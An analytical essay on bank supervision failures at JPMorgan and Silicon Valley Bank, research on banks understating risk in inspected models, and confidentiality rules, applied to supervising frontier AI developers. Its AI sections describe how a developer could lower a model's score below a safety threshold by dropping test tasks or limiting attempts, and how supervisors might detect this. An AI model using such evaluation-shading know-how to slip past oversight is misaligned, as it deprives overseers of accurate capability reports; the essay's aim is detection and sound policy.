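Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise.

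One measure of this danger is the economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything the bank expects to receive minus the present value of everything it expects to pay. The bank estimates this value, then recalculates it for a rise in interest rates. The result depends heavily on how long the bank expects depositors to stay, because low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates go up.

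Suppose a bank has $180 billion in deposits and $200 billion in assets, and the assets lose 4% of their value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes the deposits behave like two-year debt, the same rise reduces their present value by about 2%.

| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $8.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion |
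| 3 years | $8.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

By assuming that customers will stay for one more year, the bank cuts its reported exposure by about 40% without selling a single bond.

SVB had broken its own limit on this measure on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, shows that the breaches were evident in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. Examiners also noticed that the bank did not backtest its interest-rate models. They raised their concerns in written advice or spoken remarks, which did not oblige the bank to act. While SVB was still in the Federal Reserve's program for mid-sized banks, a single examiner spent two to three weeks covering interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and model risk too.

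In January 2022 SVB told its supervisors it was considering assuming a longer life for its deposits, though this did not fit the bank's experience. SVB adopted the assumption in April, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis, and the breach disappeared for a time. The evidence was poor, since many of the deposits were new and the bank had little history to go on. Rising rates also give customers a reason to move their money sooner.

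That same month SVB gave supervisors a self-assessment of its practices against the federal guidance on interest-rate risk. The assessment listed weak data controls, too few scenarios and little formal review of results. The supervisors recorded no concern and did not change their plans for the year. They had already decided to put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 so they could examine governance and liquidity first.

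SVB also added to the real risk between March and July 2022 by removing hedges that would have protected its income against rising rates. Its managers had become more worried about rates falling.

#### A second change of assumptions in October

The Federal Reserve had looked much harder at SVB's liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. In November 2021 a larger and more specialised team made six formal findings. One criticised the bank's liquidity stress test, which estimates how much cash customers would withdraw in a crisis. SVB built a better test, which showed that at the end of August 2022 the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of a crisis. At the end of September it was about $23 billion short over 90 days.

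So far, examination had worked as its supporters hope. Outsiders found a flaw in a model, the bank replaced the model, and the new one exposed a real problem, the 30-day shortfall. The bank and its supervisors then called the shortfall "operational", as if it were a matter of arranging to sell or borrow against securities. The review later concluded that SVB had apparently been violating a liquidity regulation.

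In October SVB changed two assumptions in the new test, lowering its 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in a 2023 review of several banks. Preliminary work for that review also found weak support for the assumption that many customers would wait more than 30 days before withdrawing. Moving those withdrawals into the first 30 days could have added up to $27 billion to the modeled outflow for that period.

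At about the same time, SVB's interest-rate model proved wrong. It had predicted that net interest income (what the bank earns on assets minus what it pays for funding) would increase as rates rose, but the income fell. On 15 November 2022 supervisors issued a formal finding that SVB's simulations were unreliable, and they planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. SVB had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve found that supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement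 and still had not delivered it when the bank closed.

### Withheld, unread or not acted on

The supervisors of JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank failed in different ways at different times. Sometimes they lacked information because the bank had not supplied it, sometimes they had the information but did not study it, and sometimes they understood the problem but did too little about it.

| What went wrong | JPMorgan | Silicon Valley Bank |
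|---|---|---|
| The bank did not supply the information | The portfolio's growth and results, early 2012; a misleading account of the trades, April 2012 | Little sign of this before March 2023, when supervisors heard little in advance about the sale of securities |
| Supervisors had the information and did not study it | Limit breaches and the new model, from January 2012 | The longer deposit assumption, January 2022; the bank's list of its own weaknesses, April 2022 |
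| Supervisors understood the problem and did too little | Undocumented investment decisions, from December 2010 | Weak liquidity management, from November 2021; the October 2022 assumptions; the undelivered agreement |

Some of these entries are uncertain. For example, there is no written concern about SVB's deposit assumption, but an examiner at the January meeting may have doubted it and kept quiet, which would make this a failure to act.

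Different parts of an agency can also know different things. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review, describes an internal report from late 2021 that noted SVB's breach of its interest-rate limit. Another report, in June 2022, listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital, and every bank ranked above it was smaller. In mid-February 2023 staff briefed the Federal Reserve's board, citing SVB as an example of a large bank with significant risks. The reviewers could not establish how any of this work had affected the team that supervised SVB.

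A stronger legal right to documents would have helped only with what JPMorgan withheld, and the OCC already had the power to demand those missing reports. Supervisors also failed to study some of the information they had, and for that they needed more specialists or a way to pick out the few important changes from a mass of routine reports. When they did understand a problem, they needed the confidence to act before they could prove it would cause a loss.

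SVB's supervisors had several reasons to delay a downgrade. The bank was profitable and had recently received satisfactory ratings, and in practice the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and staff in Washington had to agree on any change of rating. Staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to gather more proof before criticising a bank, although no formal policy required it. As a result, the bank operated below the supervisors' own standards for more than a year before its first downgrade.

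Michael Barr ordered the review while he was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, and it puts part of the blame on changes made under his predecessor, which is a reason for some caution. But Tarullo, who thinks that supervision of SVB "fell woefully short", notes that the shortcomings at the banks that failed that spring lasted for several years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. A policy change in 2018 can hardly be the whole explanation.

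Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' trade association, drew a different lesson in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that examiners had focused their demands on compliance processes and governance instead of enforcing liquidity and risk-management standards that they knew SVB was not meeting.

Newell spoke for banks that would like fewer findings, but much of the record supports him. In May 2022, SVB received three urgent findings about its board, its risk management and its auditors. The finding about its interest-rate model came six months later and was less urgent, although the review concluded that supervisors should have treated the bank's interest-rate problems as urgent too. Newell's distinction between process and financial risk is less convincing, because the missing backtests were a fault of process, and the bank might have found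 out earlier that its model was wrong if it had done them.

The American agencies have since moved closer to Newell's position by tying findings to material financial harm. An examiner in January 2022 could perhaps have met the OCC and FDIC's new test, because a rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. But SVB's supervisors were already slow because they wanted more proof, and requiring them to show expected harm will not make them faster.

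### How investigators traced the figures to the model changes

At both banks, investigators could later identify which model change had lowered the reported risk, when it happened and by roughly how much. They could do this because the banks had kept records and someone had the power or standing to get them.

JPMorgan investigated itself first. Its managers interviewed staff and reviewed emails, trading history, valuations and risk measures, according to the bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), which admits to poor judgment and poor escalation of problems in the first quarter. The bank had an obvious interest in how this account turned out, but the Senate subcommittee could check it against the underlying evidence because it obtained some 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded telephone calls and message exchanges.

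One of those documents was a junior trader's spreadsheet comparing the values the traders reported for their positions with the midpoint of market prices. By 16 March 2012 the difference had reached $432 million. No examiner would have known to ask for that file in advance. The London traders at the center of the affair declined to be interviewed and lived outside the Senate's subpoena power, so the investigators depended on what the traders had written and said at the time.

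The old model was the most useful thing JPMorgan kept. Because the bank could still run it, anyone could compare its figure of $129 million with the new model's $67 million for the same quarter and see the effect of the change. Without the old model, investigators would have known that the new one contained an error but had trouble saying how much the error mattered.

The Federal Reserve published its review of SVB seven weeks after the collapse, drawing on the letters and examination files it already held and on the bank's board papers and internal charts. According to CCUL, a credit union trade group, it released more than two dozen confidential supervisory documents with the review. The law also requires an independent inquiry whenever a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, so the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) produced the *Material Loss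 Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). A legislature could easily copy that requirement for AI to ensure that somebody other than the supervisor examines what the supervisor did.

These records explain why the reported risk fell, but they don't establish why the banks lost money. JPMorgan lost money because its traders held enormous positions. A correct model might have led the bank to stop them sooner, or managers might have ignored its warning as they ignored others. SVB was exposed to rising rates before it changed its deposit assumption, and it soon broke its limit again. The run also had other causes, including a downturn in the technology sector and a small circle of investors who withdrew together. The Federal Reserve warns that it is hard to divide responsibility among causes from a single event.

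The reviewers could not tell from the bank's papers, or from interviews with supervisors, why SVB's managers had relaxed the assumptions in its liquidity test in October 2022. They thought supervisors would still have had good reason to express concern, since the changes made the test much less conservative and came during severe shortfalls.

### The same sequence at an AI developer

An AI developer could repeat SVB's mistake by changing a test. Suppose a developer promises stronger security for any model that solves at least half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. In May its new model solves 54. In June the testing team removes 20 tasks as faulty, which leaves the model with 37 of 80, or 46%. The promise no longer requires the stronger security, even though the model is as capable as it was in May.

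The change might be justified, since test questions often contain mistakes. An examiner could check which tasks the team removed. The model had solved 17 of the 20, whereas a random selection would have included about 11 that it had solved. That does not prove bad faith, because a model may be able to pass a faulty task by a trick. The examiner would read the 17 tasks and ask whether the team had also looked for faults among the 46 tasks that the model failed.

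To reconstruct this sequence, the examiner would need:

- every version of the test, with the date and reason for each change and the name of whoever approved it
- the threshold in force on each date, including any exceptions
- the scores that the team had already seen when it made the change
- the saved model from May, and the old test in a form that still runs

The last item serves the same purpose as JPMorgan's old Value at Risk model. Examiners would also need dated records of changes to training, in case the model itself had changed between the two tests. Developers probably keep most of this already for their own research, but a team has little reason to preserve a test it considers faulty, and it may delete old versions unless the law requires it to keep them.

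However, records would help only after the event unless somebody read them in time. The OCC had notice of JPMorgan's new model within days, but it was mixed in with everything else a very large bank sends its supervisor. An AI supervisor could ask for a separate, much shorter notice whenever a developer changes a test or threshold and a model that was over a limit no longer is. The developer would run the old and new tests side by side and report both scores. Such notices should be rare enough for even a small team to read them all.

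A developer could avoid giving notice by weakening the test before any model reached the limit, since no model would then cross back over it. The full log of changes would still record the weakening, which is a reason to require the log as well as the notices, and to have examiners sample it as the OCC's examiners sampled model files.

Speed is a harder problem. Supervisors had fourteen months between SVB's first mention of its deposit assumption and the run, and did not finish an enforcement agreement. At JPMorgan, less than two months passed between the new model and the order to stop trading. An AI developer might lower a score in June and release the model in July. A supervisor that took as long as either of these would not act until after the release.

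### What two famous failures can prove

Defenders of bank supervision can fairly reply that JPMorgan and SVB are a biased sample. When examiners persuade a bank to correct a model before it causes losses, no committee investigates, and secrecy rules usually keep the episode private. Tarullo himself warns against treating the case studies as proof that supervision as a whole is at fault.

The SVB files contain a few of these quieter successes. Examiners got the bank to build a better liquidity test. They also concluded that its chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size, and the bank replaced the officer. If SVB had raised new capital in the autumn of 2022, the public might never have heard of either change.

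Studying more failures does not remove the bias. The Federal Reserve reports that in 2011 the inspector general reviewed 35 failures of smaller banks and found some of the patterns that later appeared at SVB, including growth that outran the bank's ability to manage risk. But because all 35 banks had failed, the review cannot show how many others had the same weaknesses and corrected them under pressure from an examiner. Years without large losses are also hard to interpret, since the OCC reported in 2000 that many banks with bad models had avoided such losses by luck.

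These two cases show that officials who have the right to inspect a dangerous model do not always catch it. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had that right, and the banks had notified them of the changes that mattered. Estimating how often such access works requires studying ordinary banks and comparing similar ones that received more or less supervision.

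## Studies of whether supervision works and whether banks game inspected models

Economists have found that American banks that get more attention from supervisors take fewer risks than others. But banks understate risk in models that supervisors have inspected, especially when they are short of capital.

### What extra attention does

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would be misleading. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing banks of similar size that rank differently within their Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors in each of the 12 districts give extra time to the district's largest banks. A bank with $20 billion in assets might rank fourth in one district and ninth in another, so it would get more attention in the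 first for a reason unrelated to its health. A district's five largest banks received 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than similar-sized banks outside the top five, according to a 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, about an early draft of the paper.

Hirtle and colleagues matched the top-ranked banks with similar lower-ranked ones. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which counts against the view that closer supervision must reduce a bank's business.

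The comparison measures the effect of more supervision on banks that all received some. It doesn't show how supervisors spent the extra hours, so it can't show whether inspecting models helped. A district's largest banks may also differ from their matches in other ways. For example, local investors may watch them more closely.

Tarullo also cites a study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021), which used a natural experiment (an outside event that changes conditions for some banks and not others) and found that on-site examination makes supervision more effective. He reads the wider research as inconsistent in its details but favourable to supervision overall. He notes that most researchers in this field work for banking agencies, since few others can see the confidential data.

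### Estimates that fall when capital depends on them

To detect gaming, researchers need to compare what a bank reported with what it would have reported if it had nothing to gain. Germany provided such a comparison when it adopted the Basel II international capital standards in 2007. Banks could now ask to set their capital requirements using their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, and 45 of 1,603 German banks did so. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, so the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, taking up to five years. Meanwhile they reported default estimates for all these loans, but only the estimates for approved groups affected their capital requirements.

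Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two of these banks, and one bank's loan is in an approved group while the other's is still waiting for approval. Both banks are estimating the same probability that the firm will default within a year, because a default on one loan normally triggers a default on the others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared such estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that they were 22 to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them.

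The typical estimate was 0.38%. If that was 22% too low, the right figure was about 0.49%, and the bank should have held €5.85 million instead of €5.19 million against an unsecured loan of €100 million.

A lower estimate could still be the more accurate one, so the researchers also checked what happened to the borrowers. They sorted the loans in approved groups into four equal sets by reported risk:

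| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate compared with the average estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, using estimates | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where a small cut in the estimated default rate reduces required capital the most. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

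Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans in the approved groups, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that the banks priced in risks that they left out of their reports. The low estimates alone could have come from honest errors, through what economists call the winner's curse. If several banks misjudge a firm, the most optimistic one will offer the best terms and win the loan, so the loans that banks make will carry estimates that are too low. But an optimistic bank should also charge less interest. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample, so this evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence that the estimates were too low.

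German supervisors had approved every model that set capital in this study. They assessed the models one at a time, so they had much less data for each judgment than the researchers had, and they could not see the interest rates. The banks also did not visibly cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans won approval. The understatement came mainly from loans made after the reform, for which supervisors had no earlier figure for comparison.

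The data cover 2008 to 2012 and loans of at least €1.5 million. They end before the ECB began the inspections that raised banks' risk-weighted assets by 12%, so they don't show how much of the problem remains.

#### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

American evidence comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) collected the default estimates that 15 large banks reported between 2010 and 2013 on loans to 7,569 borrowers. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's 69% above it.

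Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. The pattern also held for the same bank over time, so permanent differences between banks in attitudes to risk can't fully explain it. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against.

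Plosser and Santos did not test the estimates against defaults, so their results show which banks were more optimistic than their peers but not whose estimates were accurate. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, though these banks had reason to develop models that would suit them later.

In Germany the understatement was greatest for the safest borrowers, while in the American data a bank's capital mattered more for the riskier ones. Both studies explain their pattern with the same formula. The German study argues that a small cut in the risk estimate saves more capital on a safe loan, and the American study argues that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Part of the difference may come from measuring the cut in proportions or in percentage points. Because the same incentive can explain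 either pattern, each is only weak evidence that banks understated risk to save capital. The comparisons between banks with more and less capital are more convincing.

#### Trading losses at banks short of capital

Trading models can be checked against actual results every day, while loans take years to go bad. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days on which large American, European and Canadian banks lost more than their reported Value at Risk. It used 497 observations from 2002 to 2013, each covering one bank for one quarter.

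An accurate model should produce about 0.63 of these exceptions in a quarter. The overall average was 0.54, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The models were too cautious in calm years and not cautious enough during the crisis.

Exceptions also followed falls in capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a typical swing in the data), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, over twice the average. A riskier bank should not have more exceptions, because its model should produce a higher Value at Risk. Reporting a lower figure saves the bank capital at once, while any penalty comes later, if at all.

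Some banks may have had bad models and lost capital in the crisis for the same reason. To separate bad models from incentives, Begley and colleagues looked at the traffic-light test. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has good reason to avoid a fifth, which would put it in the amber zone and bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that already has five faces many of these consequences anyway, so it has less reason to avoid another. Model quality should hardly differ between the two, yet banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. However, the result rests on few banks, and most of the exceptions occurred in the crisis years.

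### How supervised banks can be safer and still shade their figures

These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Suppose closer supervision persuades a bank to tighten its lending, and its expected losses fall from 3% of its loans to 2.5%. The bank may still report a model estimate of 2%. A researcher who looks at the loans will see an improvement, while one who compares the estimate with the losses will find that the estimate is too low.

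Supervisors also influence many aspects of a bank that no formula measures. They can ask why a bank is growing so fast in one kind of lending, or whether anyone has checked borrowers' incomes, and the bank can't satisfy them just by adjusting an estimate. Once a figure determines how much capital a bank must hold, though, the bank has a reason to adjust the figure itself, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

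Replacing banks' models with simple rules does not stop banks from gaming capital requirements. Tarullo describes early rules that required capital only against credit lines longer than a year. Banks responded by offering many lines of just under a year. Supervisors inside the banks noticed this, but the public could not. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, since banks would adapt their behaviour to those models too.

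### Why supervision may keep failing

Tarullo accepts that supervision is usually fairly effective, but he argues that it will still fail badly from time to time, even under leaders who believe in it, because of how the job works.

One difficulty is that supervisors have no defined target. An environmental inspector can measure a factory's chimney emissions, but nobody can observe whether a bank is running a 1% risk of failure. Capital rules instead limit something measurable, and supervisors look for ways a bank's real risk exceeds what the rules capture. They must use their own judgment about how much of that extra risk to tolerate, so almost any bank failure can look like a supervisory failure afterwards.

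Bank balance sheets are also opaque, which makes supervisors as hard to check as banks. A bank that thinks an examiner has asked for too much can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress, but nobody complains about a flaw the examiner missed, and it may cause no losses until the next recession. In 2006, when the agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with heavy losses on these loans. Tarullo also cites a 2026 study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, which used confidential records and found that examiners become more permissive when the economy is expanding.

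His most original point is that the way agencies control their own staff discourages examiners from pursuing dangers their leaders haven't listed. Leaders can't watch every examiner, so they issue priorities, which build up into a checklist. An examiner who works through the list is safe, but one who spends three weeks on an unlisted worry may find nothing or be overruled by senior officials. If the bank hears about the overruling, it may stop listening to that examiner. These risks are immediate, while the bank's failure is distant and unlikely. Examiners may also issue findings about trivial faults in listed subjects to prove that they looked. Banks then complain of pointless demands while a serious new danger goes unexamined.

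This would explain why the banks' complaints and the critics' complaints about Silicon Valley Bank's supervision can both be right. But the evidence for it is thin, consisting largely of post-mortems on failed banks and of conversations with supervisors, which Tarullo himself calls unscientific. A better test would compare examiners with long lists of priorities to examiners with short ones.

If Tarullo is right, the case for supervising AI developers is weaker. Wills values supervision because officials can use discretion, but Tarullo describes an organisation that gradually trains its officials not to use it.

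### Would AI tools fix it?

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best remedy, though he admits this sounds like a deus ex machina. An agency would run its own model on financial data, its confidential files and banks' communications. The model would flag anomalies. Examiners would have to investigate each one and record their conclusions, and senior officials would have to record whether they agreed. Career concerns would not keep the software from flagging an unlisted subject. After a failure, anyone reviewing the file could see who had dismissed the warning.

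The gaming studies provide the strongest argument for the proposal. Researchers caught the German banks gaming their models by comparing many estimates of the same borrower's risk with one another, with interest rates and with defaults. A supervisor with the same data could run these comparisons every month, for every borrower and every bank. Much of this needs only ordinary statistics, but AI could extend it to material that nobody has time to read, such as loan files and the minutes of risk committees.

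A model that the Federal Reserve already used had indicated a possible problem with Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity, but according to Tarullo no one followed up. It isn't clear that more warnings would have helped, though a duty to record a decision might have. An agency could impose that duty now, without any AI.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 20 of 4,000 banks have a serious hidden problem. A tool that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy banks will produce 18 real warnings and 199 false ones. Examiners would have to investigate 217 banks to find the 18, and after a few months they might well start treating the tool as another checklist and closing its warnings routinely. Training the tool to be more selective is hard because bank failures are rare, and when a flagged bank doesn't fail, the agency rarely learns whether the warning was justified.

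Banks would also adapt to the tool. Much of what it reads would come from them, and they could use their own AI to find out which wording it flags. Random manual checks would limit this. The tool also would not help if an agency's leaders wanted lax supervision, since they could tell staff to dismiss its findings.

AI seems useful for searching and comparing records, provided examiners can still pursue their own suspicions. A supervisor of AI developers would have another problem, because the most capable tools would come from the companies it examines. It would at least want to avoid using a developer's model to assess that developer.

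### Which results should hold for AI developers

The gaming results depend on the bank having some freedom in how it calculates its own figure, a worse figure costing it money, and errors being hard to prove quickly. A developer that decides whether to release a model based on its own evaluations is in much the same position. It chooses the tasks and how hard to try to elicit a dangerous ability, and a high score may delay the launch or require expensive safeguards.

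Those choices can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20% of attempts. If the testers allow one attempt, it has a 20% chance of passing. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, its chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Either method may be defensible, and a team under pressure could choose the first without falsifying anything. The banking studies don't show that developers do this, but they are a good reason to check whether they do.

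A bank saves a little capital each time it lowers a risk estimate, so it has a reason to shade all of its estimates. A developer's safety framework, by contrast, usually sets thresholds, and a score matters only for which side of a threshold it falls on. Shading should therefore be most common when a model is close to a threshold, and a supervisor with few staff could concentrate on repeating those evaluations.

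The finding about banks short of capital applies less clearly to AI developers. A developer running out of money or falling behind its rivals might be the most tempted to underreport, but a rich market leader could lose more revenue from each week of delay. The German finding about new loans is more directly useful, because supervisors who look only for changes to old tests may miss underreporting if a developer introduces weak new tests instead.

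The trading results suggest that penalties should rise with each misleading report. If a developer's first misleading report brings closer scrutiny but later ones bring nothing worse, the developer will have less reason to be careful once it has been caught.

Different AI developers do not normally test the same model, but a supervisor could borrow the researchers' methods by asking each developer to run its own evaluation on one openly available model, much as several banks rate one borrower. If two developers' hacking tests gave that model scores of 40% and 42% and a third gave it 25%, the supervisor would have reason to examine the third test. As with the syndicated loans, the comparison would show which result differed from the others but not which was correct. A developer might also test the shared model more thoroughly than its own, so the supervisor would need to check that it used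 the same procedure for both.

The interest rates were informative because they showed what banks believed when their own money was at stake. For an AI developer, the counterpart is what it tells customers in contracts and sales material. A developer might tell a supervisor that its model can't carry out long hacking tasks unaided while its sales staff offer customers an agent that tests networks overnight, unattended. An examiner with access to those documents could compare the two claims.

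The German study checked banks' risk estimates against outcomes in hundreds of thousands of loan records. The same check isn't possible for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no records of outcomes. A developer could therefore understate the risk of such a catastrophe for years without being caught this way.

The evidence that supervisory attention reduces risk is also harder to apply to AI. It comes from adding hours of supervision to a system with experienced examiners, long-established rules and banks used to both. A new AI supervisor would have none of these, so its first hours might achieve less, though they might achieve more because nobody would yet have found the obvious faults. The finding that closer supervision did not slow banks' growth is weak evidence about whether it would slow AI research.

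There are too few frontier developers to repeat the comparison between Federal Reserve districts. But each developer runs many evaluations, and a supervisor could choose some at random for full inspection without telling the developer in advance which ones. If rerunning those evaluations regularly gave higher scores for dangerous abilities than the developer had reported, the supervisor would have evidence that the developer was shading its results. The next year, it could tell the developer in advance that it would inspect a particular random half of the evaluations, and see whether the developer's reports became more accurate for that half.

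## Keeping examined material secret and secure

American law compels banks to give examiners documents that they would never show to a rival or to someone suing them. It also restricts who can see those documents afterwards, which gives banks less reason to hold back. Most examination material is now digital, and these restrictions do little to protect it from hackers. An AI supervisor would need similar confidentiality rules and much better security, because some of the material it examined would be far more dangerous if it leaked.

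### The rules on confidential supervisory information

Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, a bank's ratings, examiners' working papers and anything derived from them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), written by an administrative judge, sets out the rules that applied until July 2020. The information belonged to the Federal Reserve even when the bank had a copy. The bank could share it with its parent company and with both companies' directors, officers and employees. The bank's outside lawyers and accountants could read it only on the bank's premises and could not keep copies. Other uses generally needed written permission from the Federal Reserve's general counsel.

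The rules did not cover documents that a bank had written for its own business and still held. A bank could therefore publish its own validation report on a model, but not the examiner's opinion of that report.

Federal law (18 USC 1906) makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal to outsiders the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans.

### When someone sues the bank

Shareholders who sue a bank over its losses may ask the court for the examiners' reports. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* explains the privilege that federal courts have developed for such requests. The privilege protects examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations, but a judge can override it if the shareholders have a strong enough need for the material. Only the regulator can claim the privilege, so a bank cannot use it without the regulator's support.

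Congress has never written this privilege into a statute, so when a lawsuit in federal court rests on state law, the judge applies the state's rules on privilege, even to federal records. In a case against Porter Bancorp, a federal court in Kentucky found that the state did not treat examination records as privileged, which left the FDIC's and Federal Reserve's records unprotected. The agencies asked the court to reconsider, but the parties settled before it ruled.

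A separate provision, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), lets a bank show its lawyers' advice to an examiner without losing privilege, the right to withhold that advice from an opponent in court. A company that shows such advice to other outsiders can lose that right. The provision protects only papers that were already privileged.

Lawyers disagree about whether examiners can demand privileged papers. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's in-house lawyers and examine their records. In *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a 2018 memorandum on New York University's website, seven law firms argued that regulators have no power to override the privilege.

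Section 1828(x) applies to papers that a bank gives to banking agencies and the federal consumer finance regulator, so an AI statute would need its own version. Without one, a developer's lawyers would probably advise it not to show the supervisor a legal opinion on whether a release broke the law, because people suing the developer might then be able to get it. Congress could copy this protection with almost no downside.

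### What outsiders cannot see

The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records, but it exempts anything related to bank examination reports. Unlike the privilege, this exemption applies even to people with a good reason to see the records. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders and large depositors could not look up its 31 open findings before deciding whether to keep their money there. Outside researchers can rarely study ordinary examinations either. Wills acknowledges in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability. Confidentiality limits accountability further, because outsiders can't judge decisions they never learn about.

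It is hard to tell how much more candid secrecy makes banks. JPMorgan withheld its trading results in 2012 and Rabobank's officers concealed a report, even though both banks had the usual secrecy protection. Still, a bank would probably write down less internal criticism if it expected a newspaper to publish it.

Part of the case for secrecy applies only to banks. If a supervisor published a poor rating, depositors might withdraw their money and cause a failure that would not otherwise happen. An AI developer could lose customers and investors over a bad report, but it has no depositors to start a run. A legislature could therefore require the supervisor to publish its findings after a fixed delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Developers would be somewhat less candid, but outside researchers could check the supervisor's reasoning. In a field with no agreed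 measure of safety, that benefit seems to outweigh the loss of candor.

### The leak from the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

In July 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, who had spent about eight years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he helped supervise a mid-sized bank. The New York Fed had told Goldman that he could not work on matters involving that bank until early 2015, but Goldman put him on the team advising it. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reports that Jason Gross, a friend still at the New York Fed, sent Bansal about 35 documents on about 20 occasions. Bansal passed some to senior colleagues.

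According to the charges that accompany the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist* against Goldman, one document was a 2013 survey of how the bank managed its model risk. The Board alleged that Bansal's boss told colleagues to use the survey as a guide for a sales presentation to another bank. Goldman was selling advice on how to satisfy supervisors, so knowing what they had asked and found at other banks was valuable.

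On 26 September 2014 Bansal emailed confidential material to a Goldman partner, who recognised it and told the compliance department. Goldman fired Bansal and his boss a week later. In October 2015 the bank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million and to accept limits on some advisory work for three years. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) fined it another $36.3 million after finding that its policies and training on confidential information had been inadequate since at least 2012.

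Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve Board barred Bansal from banking for life (Federal Reserve Board, 2015). A court gave Bansal two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine (American Banker, *Ex-Goldman Banker Sentenced; JPM Backs 'Flash Boys' Heroes*). Gross also received probation and community service (Kass, 2016, *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman*). Bansal's boss fought the Board's case for years before agreeing to a permanent ban in April 2022 (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

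The penalties were large for Goldman and light for the two men who took the documents. The leak ended because one recipient recognised what he had been sent and reported it, and no agency can rely on that happening. An AI supervisor's secret test questions might be the most tempting material to leak. A former examiner could give a developer many of them from memory, so the supervisor would have to keep replacing them.

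### The intrusion into the OCC's email

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC about unusual activity by an account with administrator access to the agency's email. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said the intruder had read emails and attachments containing supervisory information from their banks.

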